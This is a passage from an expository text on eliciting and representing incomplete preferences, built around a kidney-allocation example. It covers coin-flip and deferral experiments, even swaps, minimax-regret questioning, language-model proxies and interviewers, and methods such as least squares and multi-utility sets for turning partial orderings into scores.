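If people flipped the coin because they were indifferent, and indifferent people chose at random when forced, the last two figures should match. If the people who flipped leaned the same way as everyone else, the first and last should match. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many of these people apparently had a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

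In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues recruited larger groups and gave each person 40 comparisons of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. They then compared several explanations for the coin flips of the 106 people who flipped at least once. A model in which people flip when the patients are nearly equal in value predicted best for 29 people, and one in which they flip when both patients have strong claims predicted best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, predicted best for 30.

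A model in which people flip a coin unless one patient is sufficiently better on every attribute was not the best model for anyone. The nine open kidney pairs are open because neither patient is better on every attribute. Chaining can't order pairs with such conflicts, but most people still seem to choose between the patients. People should therefore be asked about a pair before it is judged incomparable.

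"Flip a coin" is an ambiguous answer, though, because it gives a way to allocate the kidney without a reason. Someone might choose it because she thinks a lottery is fair, or because she doesn't want responsibility for the decision. AI developers who train systems on such answers face the same ambiguity.

### Ruling out other explanations

One way to separate indecision from indifference is to charge people for putting off a choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since she can take either option. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used deferral to look for ranges of sure payments that people couldn't rank against a lottery. But Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object in *Difficult Decisions* that people might also defer to keep their options open or because they expect to learn more about what they want. Deferral alone therefore can't distinguish an incomparable pair from one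 the person hasn't finished thinking about.

Gerasimou's experiment combined deferral with the freedom to choose several options. It used 50 menus of gift-card pairs, each pair worth £20, and half of the 282 participants could defer at a cost of 30p. Just over half of those in the analysis who could defer did so at least once, and they put off 12% of the choices between two options. About 13% of this group were perfectly consistent when they chose, compared with 4% of those who always had to choose. Allowing up to ten of the 50 decisions to deviate, an incomplete ordering was the best match for a third of the people who could defer, and a complete one for a quarter. An earlier experiment, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), likewise found that incomplete but transitive preferences better explained many deferrers' choices.

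Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used random choice instead of delay. Participants compared a bet on a ball from an urn of unknown composition with a list of lotteries whose known chance of winning rose step by step. In each comparison, they could let chance decide between the two. The list works as a small-improvement test because someone indifferent between the bet and a 45% chance of winning should prefer a 46% chance to the bet. Indifference can therefore explain leaving the decision to chance at one step at most, but many participants did so over a range of steps.

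Participants who chose to randomize might still have had complete preferences and liked the protection that randomizing gives against unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl therefore measured how much people would pay to randomize, and took a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incompleteness. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl found that mistakes and intransitive indifference could not explain this.

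Halevy and colleagues separated the explanations more finely. They showed 218 people pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger or randomize between the two bets. Participants also compared each bet with lotteries of known odds and could give a range of odds over which they would let chance decide. They randomized between the bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases, and a wish to hedge another 38%. The other 30% didn't fit even very general models of complete preferences. Halevy and colleagues treat the 30% as a lower bound, because behaviour that fits a complete ordering doesn't prove that the person has one.

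Two of their pairs are especially relevant to outcomes with several attributes. One was a pair of squares, which differ only in side length, and the other was a pair of rectangles, which differ in height and width. The areas were almost the same in both pairs, and people were about equally good at picking the larger shape. But they gave even odds in half the rounds with the squares and only 18% with the rectangles. They gave a range of odds in 32% of rounds with the squares and 54% with the rectangles. The extra dimension seems to have made people indifferent less often and undecided more often.

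Every participant wanted to bet on the larger shape, and one shape was larger, so these gaps came from ignorance of a fact. The experiment is strong evidence that people can fail to rank options without being indifferent, but it can't show that their values are incomparable. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants who knew the odds are better evidence of incomparable values, although they could have had a preference and been unsure of it.

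### Next steps for the kidney pair

For YFH and ORH, a program can start with the four answers that Nielsen and Rigotti offered. If the respondent ranks one patient higher, the program records the preference. If she ranks them exactly the same, it improves each patient slightly in turn and checks that she then prefers the improved one. If she doesn't know, it asks what she would want to find out and returns to the comparison when she has the information. It should conclude that she finds the patients incomparable only if she has finished thinking and two successive improvements still don't produce a preference.

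| Result | What the program does | Open pairs left, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers one patient | records the preference and chains from it | 7 |
| She is indifferent | records a tie and may pick either | 6 |
| She is undecided | waits, then asks again | 9 |
| She finds them incomparable | keeps the gap and stops asking | 9 |

The last two results leave the same partial ordering, so the program has to store separately why the comparison is open. Otherwise it may keep asking a respondent who has already given her considered answer, or never return to one who only needed more time. If a kidney becomes available while the comparison is open, the exchange needs a rule for choosing without the respondent's ranking.

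## Closing open comparisons by asking about trade-offs

A respondent willing to answer more questions doesn't have to rank all nine open kidney pairs one by one, because chaining extends each new answer as it extended her original statements. Suppose she puts the young heavy drinker above the old light drinker when both are otherwise healthy (YFH above ORH). As before, this also puts YFH above ORC, so one answer closes two pairs.

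### How far an answer reaches

As in Szpilrajn's proof, ranking x above y also ranks everything better than x above everything worse than y. This answer therefore settles the most comparisons when x was low in the ordering before the question and y was high.

| Question | If she picks the first patient | If she picks the second patient |
|---|---|---|
| YFH or ORH? | closes 2 pairs, leaves 24 of the 48 rankings | closes 2 pairs, leaves 24 rankings |
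| YFC or ORH? | closes 7 pairs, leaves 4 rankings | closes 1 pair, leaves 44 rankings |

Six of the nine pairs are like YFH and ORH, where each side has one advantage. The other three are like YFC and ORH, where one side has one advantage and the other has two. Asking about YFC and ORH closes seven pairs only if she prefers a 30-year-old with both other disadvantages to a 70-year-old with neither. If all 48 rankings were equally likely, it would close 1.5 pairs on average. The question about YFH and ORH is therefore a better start, unless the program has reason to think she puts age first.

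A program can also infer more from an answer by interpreting it more broadly. Here are three interpretations of her answer that YFH comes before ORH.

| Reading | Comparisons added | Open pairs closed | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns only these two patients | YFH ≻ ORH | 2 | 24 |
| It also holds when both patients have had cancer | YFH ≻ ORH, YFC ≻ ORC | 3 | 14 |
| Age outweighs everything else | YFC ≻ ORH | 7 | 4 |

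Extending her answer to patients who have had cancer excludes 10 of the 24 rankings that fit what she actually said, and "age outweighs everything else" excludes 20 of them. The broader a statement is, the more likely it is to go beyond what she meant. For example, the pooled order from the kidney survey fits the first two readings but not the last.

The broadest reading depends on a single comparison, so the program can check it by asking whether she would give the kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer rather than to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. If she says yes, all seven comparisons follow from her own answers. Otherwise, the program should keep to a narrower reading.

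### Why a full ranking can take six questions

Any yes-or-no question splits the remaining rankings into two groups, and the larger contains at least half of them. In the worst case, at least 48/2ᵏ rankings are therefore left after k answers. After five answers that is 48/32 = 1.5, so at least two rankings remain and she needs a sixth question. In general, whichever questions the program chooses, identifying one of N rankings takes at least log₂ N questions, rounded up, in the worst case.

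Six questions are also enough here. Ranking the three patients with a single disadvantage takes up to three questions and leaves eight possible rankings. Three more questions can each halve that number. Some respondents need fewer questions, such as someone whose ranking matches the survey's pooled order, who needs only five.

| Question | Answer | Pairs closed | Pairs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
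| YRC or YFH? | YRC | 2 | 7 |
| YFH or ORH? | YFH | 3 | 4 |
| ORC or OFH? | ORC | 1 | 3 |
| YFC or ORC? | YFC | 2 | 1 |
| ORH or YFC? | ORH | 1 | 0 |

If the program assumes that she adds up points for each attribute, only 12 orderings remain and four questions are enough. But this assumption is another broad reading of what she has said.

With more attributes, a full ranking soon takes more questions than most people would answer. The counts of rankings given earlier imply at least 21 questions for four two-valued attributes, 64 for five and 458 for seven. But choosing one option seldom requires a full ranking.

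### Even swaps

In *Even swaps*, Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1998) describe a method that requires judgments only about the available options. An even swap changes an option on one attribute and makes up for the change on another, so that the altered option is exactly as good as the original. The person keeps making swaps until one option dominates the rest.

Hilton (2022), in *Making Decisions*, reproduces their example of Alan Miller, a computer scientist who needs an office for his consulting practice.

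| | Parkway | Lombard | Baranov | Montana | Pierpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute (minutes) | 45 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Customer access | 50% | 80% | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| Office services | A | B | C | A | C |
| Size (square feet) | 800 | 700 | 500 | 950 | 700 |
| Monthly cost | $1,850 | $1,700 | $1,500 | $1,900 | $1,750 |

Lombard dominates Pierpoint. Montana costs $50 more than Parkway but is at least as good on everything else, and Miller drops Parkway as well. That leaves three offices, and he proceeds as follows:

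1. He lengthens Baranov's commute from 20 to 25 minutes and decides that raising its customer access from 70% to 78% would make up for it. All three commutes are now equal, so he can ignore them.
2. He sets all office services to B. For Baranov this is an improvement, which he balances by adding $200 to the cost. For Montana it is a loss, which he balances by taking $100 off.
3. Baranov now costs $1,700, the same as Lombard, and has less space and slightly worse access. Lombard dominates it.
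4. He adds 250 square feet to Lombard and $250 to its cost. It now has the same space as Montana but costs $1,950 to Montana's $1,800, and its access is worse. Montana dominates it.

The result is a chain through two offices that don't exist:

Montana ∼ Montana with B services at $1,800 ≻ Lombard with 950 square feet at $1,950 ∼ Lombard.

Two of the steps are ties, so the conclusion depends on how accurate the swaps are. Montana costs $200 a month more than Lombard, so it is the better choice as long as the extra space and better services are together worth at least that much to Miller. He valued them at $350, so he has some room for error.

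Each kidney attribute has only two values, which is too coarse for swaps, but age and drinking both vary by degree. To compare YFH with ORH, a program could ask at what age a light drinker would have the same claim as the 30-year-old heavy drinker, if both are otherwise healthy. If the respondent says 60, then YFH ranks equal to a 60-year-old light drinker, who ranks above a 70-year-old light drinker, so YFH ranks above ORH.

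Sometimes a swap is impossible because no change in one attribute is large enough to compensate for the change in another. Bhattacharjya and Kephart, in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, describe a manager choosing between Alice, who has six years of experience and scores 3 for technical skills, and Chris, who has two years and scores 4. The manager would give up one of Alice's years to raise her score to 4, after which Alice dominates Chris. If that one point were worth more to the manager than all six years, the swap would be impossible. The program could then cut Alice's experience to two years instead and ask how much her technical score would have to rise to compensate. They prove that at least one of the two swaps is always possible if values add up across attributes and each attribute varies continuously.

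Their program also uses each answer to predict which swaps are likely to help. In simulations with eight options and five attributes, this reduced the average number of steps, including those that needed no answer, from 14.4 to 11.5. Real users seem to appreciate such help. In *Observations from computer-supported Even Swaps experiments using the Smart-Swaps software*, Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Lievonen (2005) tested a different program on 20 engineering students. The program's suggestions seemed most useful on large problems.

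### How swaps go wrong

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that the order of the swaps systematically affected people's choices, though in theory it shouldn't, because small biases built up from one swap to the next. They traced these biases to two known effects: loss aversion, which makes a loss seem larger than an equal gain, and scale compatibility, which gives extra weight to the attribute in which a person states the answer.

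Loss aversion tends to favour whichever option the person alters. When Miller takes away some of Montana's services, he is likely to ask for too large a discount. When he adds space to Lombard, he is likely to accept too small a rise in cost. Both altered offices end up slightly better than the originals, so an office that he alters several times can gain an unfair advantage.

The wording of a question can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the kidney respondent answers both of these:

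| Question (both patients otherwise healthy) | Answer | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How old would a light drinker have to be to have the same claim as a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day? | 60 | YFH ≻ ORH |
| How much would a 30-year-old have to drink to have the same claim as a 70-year-old light drinker? | three drinks a day | ORH ≻ YFH |

Both biases push towards this contradiction. Respondents give more weight to whichever attribute they answer in, years of age or number of drinks. Each answer also makes the altered patient worse on that attribute, and loss aversion makes the change seem larger than it is. A program that asked only one of these questions would close the pair without detecting the contradiction. Asking both takes longer, but it reveals any disagreement, in which case the pair should stay open.

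### Asking only what could change the decision

Miller gave exact figures, although it was enough to know that two advantages were together worth more than $200. Minimax-regret elicitation uses this by working with ranges instead of exact values. Questioning stops when no answer could make much difference to the choice.

Suppose three patients, YRC, YFH and ORH, are waiting, and the respondent's values can be expressed as points that add up. Her answers so far put youth at 6 to 8 points, rare drinking at 3 to 6 and good health at 1 to 5. For each patient who could be chosen, the program calculates the largest number of points by which another patient could outscore them.

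| Choice | YRC could be better by | YFH could be better by | ORH could be better by | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRC | – | 2 | never better | 2 |
| YFH | 5 | – | 0 | 5 |
| ORH | 7 | 5 | – | 7 |

Let U be the set of scoring functions u that fit her answers. The maximum regret of choosing x is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) over all u in U and all available options x′. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is YRC.

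Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, base the next question on the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most, here YFH. They find the most uncertain value in those two options and ask whether it lies above the middle of its range. Here, the question is whether good health is worth more than 3 points. If it isn't, YFH can no longer score higher than YRC, so the maximum regret is zero and the program can stop, even though no attribute's exact points are known. If it is, the maximum regret stays at 2 and the next question is about drinking.

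Few people can say directly how many points something is worth, so Boutilier and colleagues ask them to make choices instead. In their car-rental example, a customer chooses between a particular car and a gamble that gives her the best car with probability q and the worst car otherwise. If the best car scores 1 and the worst scores 0, preferring the particular car means its score is at least q.

The stopping rule can be strict or lenient. *RIGA* (2023) stops the questions once the maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance, and a tolerance of zero guarantees the best option. Rankings alone cannot support a lenient rule, because they don't show how much worse the second-best option is.

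Tests with simulated users suggest that this saves many questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) models a car-rental service with 61 billion possible configurations and 378 unknown values. Most of the strategies tested reduced the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The program also skips comparisons that follow by transitivity from earlier answers. Asking only for simple comparisons worked well for about the first ten questions but less well after that.

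*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the method to sequences of decisions. It found nearly optimal plans in fewer than 50 questions, while about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the user's values remained. Proving that the plans were nearly optimal took more questions.

*UCP-Networks* (2013) acknowledges that a program choosing one question at a time can overlook two questions that reduce regret only if both are asked. Critics also find minimax regret too cautious because it guards against the worst case, however unlikely. Adding a third option can also change which of two others it recommends. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good estimates of the probabilities are often unavailable, and that a few questions usually make the worst case mild. However, they assume that people answer consistently and that the questions don't affect people's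 preferences.

### Language models as proxies and interviewers

A language model can reduce the work further by answering some of the questions itself. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues used one to help assign university courses. Each student writes one description of what she wants, such as classes close together so she gets a day off. The language model then compares pairs of schedules for her, and a second model uses these comparisons to estimate how much she values each schedule.

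In simulations, this made students' schedules 19.3% more valuable to them than schedules based only on their initial course ratings. An existing system that asked each student 20 comparison questions achieved a 14.2% improvement. Llama 3.1 turned each simulated student's known values into a written description, which may have been more complete than a real student's would be.

The language models gave the right answer at least 71% of the time. This is accurate enough for estimating values, because errors can partly cancel out across many answers and Soumalias and colleagues trained the second model to tolerate mistakes. But this accuracy is much too low for chaining. If 71% of answers were right and the errors were independent, both answers in a chain of two would be right only about half the time, and all three answers in a chain of three would be right 36% of the time. A program that chains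 answers should therefore treat a proxy's answers as predictions and keep them separate from what the person has said.

Other systems let the language model ask the questions. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, gave each bidder in an auction a proxy that can ask how much she would pay for a set of goods, or whether she would prefer a different set at the current prices. One version starts with an open question in ordinary language. When a proxy estimates a value that the bidder hasn't stated, it reports only 75% of the estimate to avoid bidding too much. In tests where a language model played the bidders, the best design came close to the most efficient allocation with up to five times fewer questions than a standard method.

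Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained Gemma 7B to interview viewers for film recommendations. They took complete viewer profiles and removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific. At each step, another model wrote the question that would recover the missing piece. Gemma 7B learned to ask these questions in reverse order, so it starts with genres and asks about favourite directors later.

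This training rewards the model for recovering the whole profile, including details that don't affect which film to recommend. A regret-based program would skip those details. Li and colleagues found that even newer models sometimes fail to identify when they already have enough information to act.

### Preferences formed by the questions

The kidney respondent may never have thought about how many years of age could make up for heavy drinking. If she answers "60", she may be reporting a view she already held or forming one on the spot. Forming one isn't necessarily a fault, since Bhattacharjya and Kephart recommend even swaps partly for people who need to look at the options before they know what they prefer.

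Different questions might have led her to a different view. A program can test for this by asking about the same trade-off again later, in different words and with details of the other patient changed. If her answers agree, it can record the preference, even if she formed it during the interview. If they keep changing with the wording, she is undecided, and choosing one version of the question amounts to choosing the patient for her.

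The studies of proxies and interviewers cannot show how often this happens, because their simulated people's values or descriptions were fixed before the first question. A language model that interviews real people also generates the wording of its questions, so two respondents with similar views could get different questions and end up with different rankings.

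## Turning a partial ordering into numbers

A kidney exchange's algorithm cannot use a partial ordering directly, because it chooses between tied sets of trades by adding up a weight for each patient. Many other programs also need a numerical score for each outcome, and someone who has made three all-else-equal statements hasn't supplied numerical scores.

A score u respects her statements if u(x) > u(y) whenever she prefers x to y. But any two numbers can be compared, so a single score also gives an order or a tie for each of the nine pairs of patients she left open. Methods of producing scores differ in how they treat those pairs, and some reverse comparisons she did make.

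### Adding points for each attribute

The most common assumption is that values add up. Suppose a patient gets *a* points for being young, *d* for drinking rarely and *h* for being otherwise healthy. YFH then scores *a* + *h* and ORH scores *d* + *h*. The health points cancel, so the comparison depends only on whether *a* is larger than *d*. The result must therefore be the same when both patients have had cancer.

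This is why points can produce only 12 of the 48 possible rankings. The points for the three attributes can be in any of six orders. If *a* > *d* > *h*, the patients with one disadvantage rank YRC, YFH, ORH, and those with two rank YFC, ORC, OFH. The only undecided comparison is between ORH, with *d* + *h* points, and YFC, with *a* points. Each of the six orders therefore allows two rankings instead of eight. With four attributes, using points reduces the number of possible rankings from 1,680,384 to 336, so finding the right one takes at least nine yes-or-no questions in the worst case instead of 21.

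If a narrower class of value functions still fits a person's answers, it supports every prediction that a broader class does, and may support more. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) counts this as an advantage of simpler models. But the extra predictions are reliable only if her values are additive. A program can test this by asking about the same trade-off twice, once with two healthy patients (YFH or ORH) and once with two who have had cancer (YFC or ORC). If she favours youth in one case and rare drinking in the other, no assignment of points fits her answers.

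### Scores estimated from people's choices

Freedman and colleagues estimated their weights from the 8,092 choices in their survey. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile i a positive score pᵢ. The chance that a randomly selected respondent chooses i over j is then

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Only the ratio of the two scores matters, or equivalently the difference between their logarithms. The researchers could therefore set the top score to 1.

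| Profile | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| YRH | 1.000 |
| YRC | 0.236 |
| YFH | 0.103 |
| ORH | 0.070 |
| YFC | 0.036 |
| ORC | 0.024 |
| OFH | 0.011 |
| OFC | 0.003 |

The order is one of the 12 that can result from adding up points for each attribute, and the logarithms of the scores are nearly additive. If they were exactly additive, each attribute would always divide a patient's score by the same factor. Instead, heavy drinking divides the score by 6 to 10, depending on the other two attributes. Being 70 divides it by 9 to 14, and having had cancer divides it by about 3 or 4.

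The scores add distances between the profiles, but they fill no gaps in the survey, because the respondents had compared all 28 pairs. YRH scores over four times as much as YRC, which under the model corresponds to 81% of people choosing YRH over YRC. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean saving the YRH patient is four times as important. They therefore repeated their kidney exchange simulation with equally spaced weights, from 1 for YRH down to 0.993 for OFC, and the algorithm matched almost the same proportion of patients with each profile as before.

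The ranking itself had a large effect. Without it, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. With the ranking, it matched YRH patients nearly twice as often as OFC patients. Almost all of the difference was among patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

The exact weights can still matter in a single decision. Suppose one set of trades would give kidneys to a YRH and an OFC patient, and another to a YRC and a YFH patient. The first set has the higher total under the estimated scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second has the higher total under the equally spaced weights (1.997 to 1.993). Such conflicts were apparently too rare in the simulation, or too evenly balanced, to change the overall proportions.

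### Scores from a few comparisons

Most people will not compare every pair. Suppose someone has made five comparisons among outcomes A to E. She prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E. The table shows three ways to score the outcomes.

| Outcome | Wins minus losses | Least-squares fit | Wins minus losses after chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2/3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −2/3 | −2 |
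| D | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Adding up wins and losses gives A and B the same score, although she said that A was better. B scores as high as A only because she compared it with more outcomes, and if she also preferred B to some outcome F, B would score higher than A. The method also counts the same information twice. Her preference for A over C already follows from her other statements, but including it doubles the gap between A and C from 2 points to 4.

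A least-squares fit treats each stated preference as a gap of one point and chooses the scores that come closest to producing all the gaps. It minimizes the sum of

(u(x) − u(y) − 1)²

over all stated preferences x ≻ y. Only differences count, so we can set B to 0. D and E then get −1. A and C would ideally get 1 and −1, but that would put them two points apart, and the fit also wants a gap of one between them. Scores of 2/3 and −2/3 spread the error evenly, so that each of the three comparisons misses its target by a third of a point.

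The fit puts A back above B. It also ranks C above D and E, although she never compared C with either, whereas the first method ranks D and E above C. The fit ranks C higher only because of the redundant statement that A is better than C, which pulls the scores of A and C closer together. Without that statement, C would tie with D and E.

This kind of fit is standard in a branch of decision analysis where people say how many times better one option is than another. Taking logarithms turns those ratios into differences, so the method is called logarithmic least squares. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) reviews how this and other methods deal with missing comparisons. The fit has a unique solution, apart from the choice of zero point, if and only if the comparisons link all the options, directly or through others.

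If the stated preferences don't connect all the options, the program has to place the separate groups relative to each other. For example, if a person says only that A is better than C and B is better than D, the fit puts the two options in each pair one point apart but doesn't determine how the pairs compare. Giving both pairs the same average would then tie A with B and put A above D, though no statement supports either comparison.

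### When a fit reverses a stated preference

A fit can even contradict a statement when there is no cycle to force it. Suppose someone prefers x to y. There are also four outcomes p₁ to p₄ and four outcomes q₁ to q₄. For each i from 1 to 4, she prefers pᵢ to qᵢ, qᵢ to x, and pᵢ to y. These 13 statements are consistent, since we can satisfy them all by ranking the p's first, then the q's, then x, then y. The least-squares scores are:

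| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| each pᵢ | 10/7 |
| each qᵢ | 5/7 |
| y | 1/7 |
| x | 0 |

This puts y 1/7 above x, even though the person said that x is better. Each chain from pᵢ through qᵢ and x to y has three steps, which implies a gap of three points, but the direct statement that pᵢ is better than y implies a gap of one. Four such conflicts push y up, and only the statement that x is better than y holds it down. The conflicts arise only because every preference is treated as the same size, when the person said that each pᵢ is better than y but not by how much. Reversing her preference between x and y barely reduces the error. The smallest total squared error is 16/7 (about 2.29), and tying x with y would raise it only to 7/3 (about 2.33).

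Csató and Rónyai (2015), in *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices and Weighting Methods*, proved that such reversals can be arbitrarily large. Their smallest example has seven options and 11 comparisons. A rival technique, the eigenvector method, can also reverse a stated preference, and its ranking can depend on how many times better each preferred option is assumed to be, a number the person never gave. In an example with eight options, assuming "three times better" ranks the second option above the first, even though the person said the first was better. Assuming "four times better" ranks the first above the second. In least squares, this number never affects the ranking.

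The most direct remedy is to require the fit to place u(x) above u(y) by at least some small margin for every stated preference of x over y. *Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* (2019) adds ordering constraints to logarithmic least squares. In the example, x would end up just above y, by whatever margin the programmer chose.

Csató (2023), in *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices*, found another remedy, which is to fill in the missing comparisons before calculating any scores. For any three options, the ratio of the first to the third should equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. The method chooses the missing entries to make the largest mismatch as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Csató proved that if the stated preferences contain no cycle, scores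 then calculated by least squares or the eigenvector method will not reverse any of those preferences.

The proof also suggests a simpler method, which is to chain the statements first and then count wins minus losses. The last column of the table for A to E shows these scores. If x is better than y, then after chaining, x also beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y, so x gets the higher score. In the example with 13 statements, x gets −7 and y gets −9.

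These remedies preserve the preferences the person stated, but the scores still compare every pair that those preferences leave undecided. In the kidney example, chaining and counting gives YRH 7 points, each patient with one disadvantage 2, each patient with two −2, and OFC −7. Least squares on the 12 direct comparisons produces the same order. Both methods rank patients by how many preferred values they have, so they place ORH above YFC. A respondent who puts age before everything else would prefer YFC, but her three statements would not show this.

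### Short-range and long-range preferences

All-else-equal statements are short-range preferences, because they compare outcomes that differ in only one respect. People also have long-range preferences between outcomes many steps apart, and the two kinds can conflict. Suppose a host with room for 100 guests thinks that one more guest always makes a party better, but also that a party gets unpleasantly crowded above 94 guests. Chaining the first preference ranks 100 guests above 94, while the second ranks 94 above 100, so together they form a cycle.

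A program can compromise between preferences by scoring each one separately and adding the scores. Suppose the score for the host's first preference rises by 2 points with every guest, while the score for the second is 0 up to 94 guests and falls by 2 points with every guest after that. The total would stay constant above 94 guests, but only because both scores happen to use steps of 2 points. Before adding the scores, the program needs to put them on a common scale, which the host hasn't given.

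| Each score divided by | Gain per guest from the first preference | Loss per guest above 94 from the second |
|---|---|---|
| its best value minus its average | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| its best value minus its worst | 0.01 | 0.17 |

If the host cares equally about both preferences, 94 guests is the best choice on both scales. If she cares a hundred times less about crowding, the best choice is still 94 on the first scale but 100 on the second.

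The first scale gives a lot of influence to a preference that ranks a few outcomes below the rest and treats the rest as equal. This is somewhat appealing because such a preference seldom conflicts with others. It gives much less influence to a preference that ranks only a few outcomes above the rest. If the host enjoyed crowding above 94 guests instead of disliking it, each guest would add only 0.17 points to the second score. Choosing a scale therefore means deciding which of her preferences should take priority.

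### Keeping a set of scores

A program can avoid filling the gaps by keeping several scores and trusting them only when they agree. A multi-utility representation is a set U of functions such that

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Three functions are enough to represent the kidney respondent's partial ordering. One gives 1 to young patients and 0 to old ones, and the other two do the same for drinking and health. All three place YRH at least as high as YFC. The age function places YFH above ORH and the drinking function does the reverse, so that pair stays unranked. Together the functions give exactly the 19 comparisons that follow from her statements.

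Any relation that is transitive and ranks every outcome at least as high as itself can be represented by a set of functions, where x is at least as good as y exactly when every function gives x at least as high a number as y. To build the set, define a function for each outcome z that gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity ensures that every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1. Conversely, suppose every function gives x at least as high a number as y. The function built from y gives y a 1, because y is at least as good as itself, so it must also give x a 1, which means that x is at least as good as y.

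The conditions become stricter if the functions must be continuous, so that nearly identical outcomes get nearly identical scores, or if there can be only finitely many functions. In *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, Ok (2002) proved early results for preferences without too many gaps. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) found that the conditions are surprisingly weak unless the set of functions must be finite. According to *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024), a finite set is enough if the preferences meet a one-sided continuity condition and every infinite collection of outcomes includes at least two that are ranked against each other.

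Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended the idea to lotteries in 2004. Each function now gives a lottery its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists the conditions. When there are finitely many prizes, preferences have such a representation exactly when they satisfy:

- **Reflexivity and transitivity**: every lottery is at least as good as itself, and comparisons chain.
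- **Independence**: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare. If the respondent prefers YRH to YFH, she also prefers an even chance of YRH or OFC to an even chance of YFH or OFC.
- **Continuity**: if a comparison holds for mixtures whose proportions come closer and closer to some limit, it also holds at the limit.

These are the standard conditions for a single expected-utility function, except completeness. With infinitely many prizes, they remain necessary but are generally not sufficient. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows when a different continuity condition is enough.

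A program that maximizes only one function from such a set can miss a strict preference. The age function alone ties YRH with YFC, so a program using it might give the kidney to YFC, although the respondent strictly prefers YRH. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that the sets Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok construct typically include some functions with this fault. Evren identifies the preferences over lotteries for which a compact set of continuous functions can preserve every strict preference. In the kidney example, we can replace the three functions with the point scores of 4, 2 and 1 used earlier, giving each attribute the 4 points in turn.

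### The fewest functions

A smaller set of functions is easier to store and explain. *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) calls the smallest possible number of functions the dimension of the ordering. When there are finitely many outcomes and no ties, this equals Dushnik and Miller's dimension, which counts rankings. *Planarity and dimension I* (2025) describes this dimension geometrically as the number of coordinates needed to place the outcomes so that one is better than another exactly when it is at least as high on every coordinate. For the kidney ordering, the three attributes can serve as the coordinates.

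The number of functions can also be smaller than the number of attributes. The menu with a main course, soup and wine has three attributes, but its conditional preferences leave only one pair of dinners unordered, so two functions represent the ordering, one for each way to rank that pair. The dinner with soup and wine needs only one function because its ordering is complete.

Finding the smallest set of functions is hard in general. *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (Felsner and Mustață, 2015) explains that a program can quickly test whether two rankings are enough, but that testing for three or any larger fixed number is NP-complete, as Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1982. Felsner and Mustață proved that testing for three remains NP-complete even when no chain has more than two outcomes. Approximating the smallest number of rankings needed, called the order's dimension,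 is also hard.

A program that only needs to answer questions about preferences can use a larger set of functions than necessary, or search for chains instead. A small set is more useful for showing someone the different ways she could settle her trade-offs. For this purpose, *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) first collects enough functions to reproduce both the comparisons and the gaps, then uses integer programming to find how many it can drop.

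### Necessary and possible preference

Robust ordinal regression considers every function that fits the person's answers. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines x as necessarily preferred to y if x is at least as good as y under all of these functions, and possibly preferred if x is at least as good under at least one.

If any function is allowed, a necessary preference is an entailed comparison. Programs usually allow only additive functions, and more comparisons then count as necessary preferences. The table shows how many of the nine open kidney pairs remain open after each answer.

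| Respondent's answers | Open pairs if any ranking is allowed | Open pairs if points must add up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 9 |
| YFH ≻ ORH | 7 | 6 |
| YFH ≻ ORH and YRC ≻ YFH | 4 | 1 |

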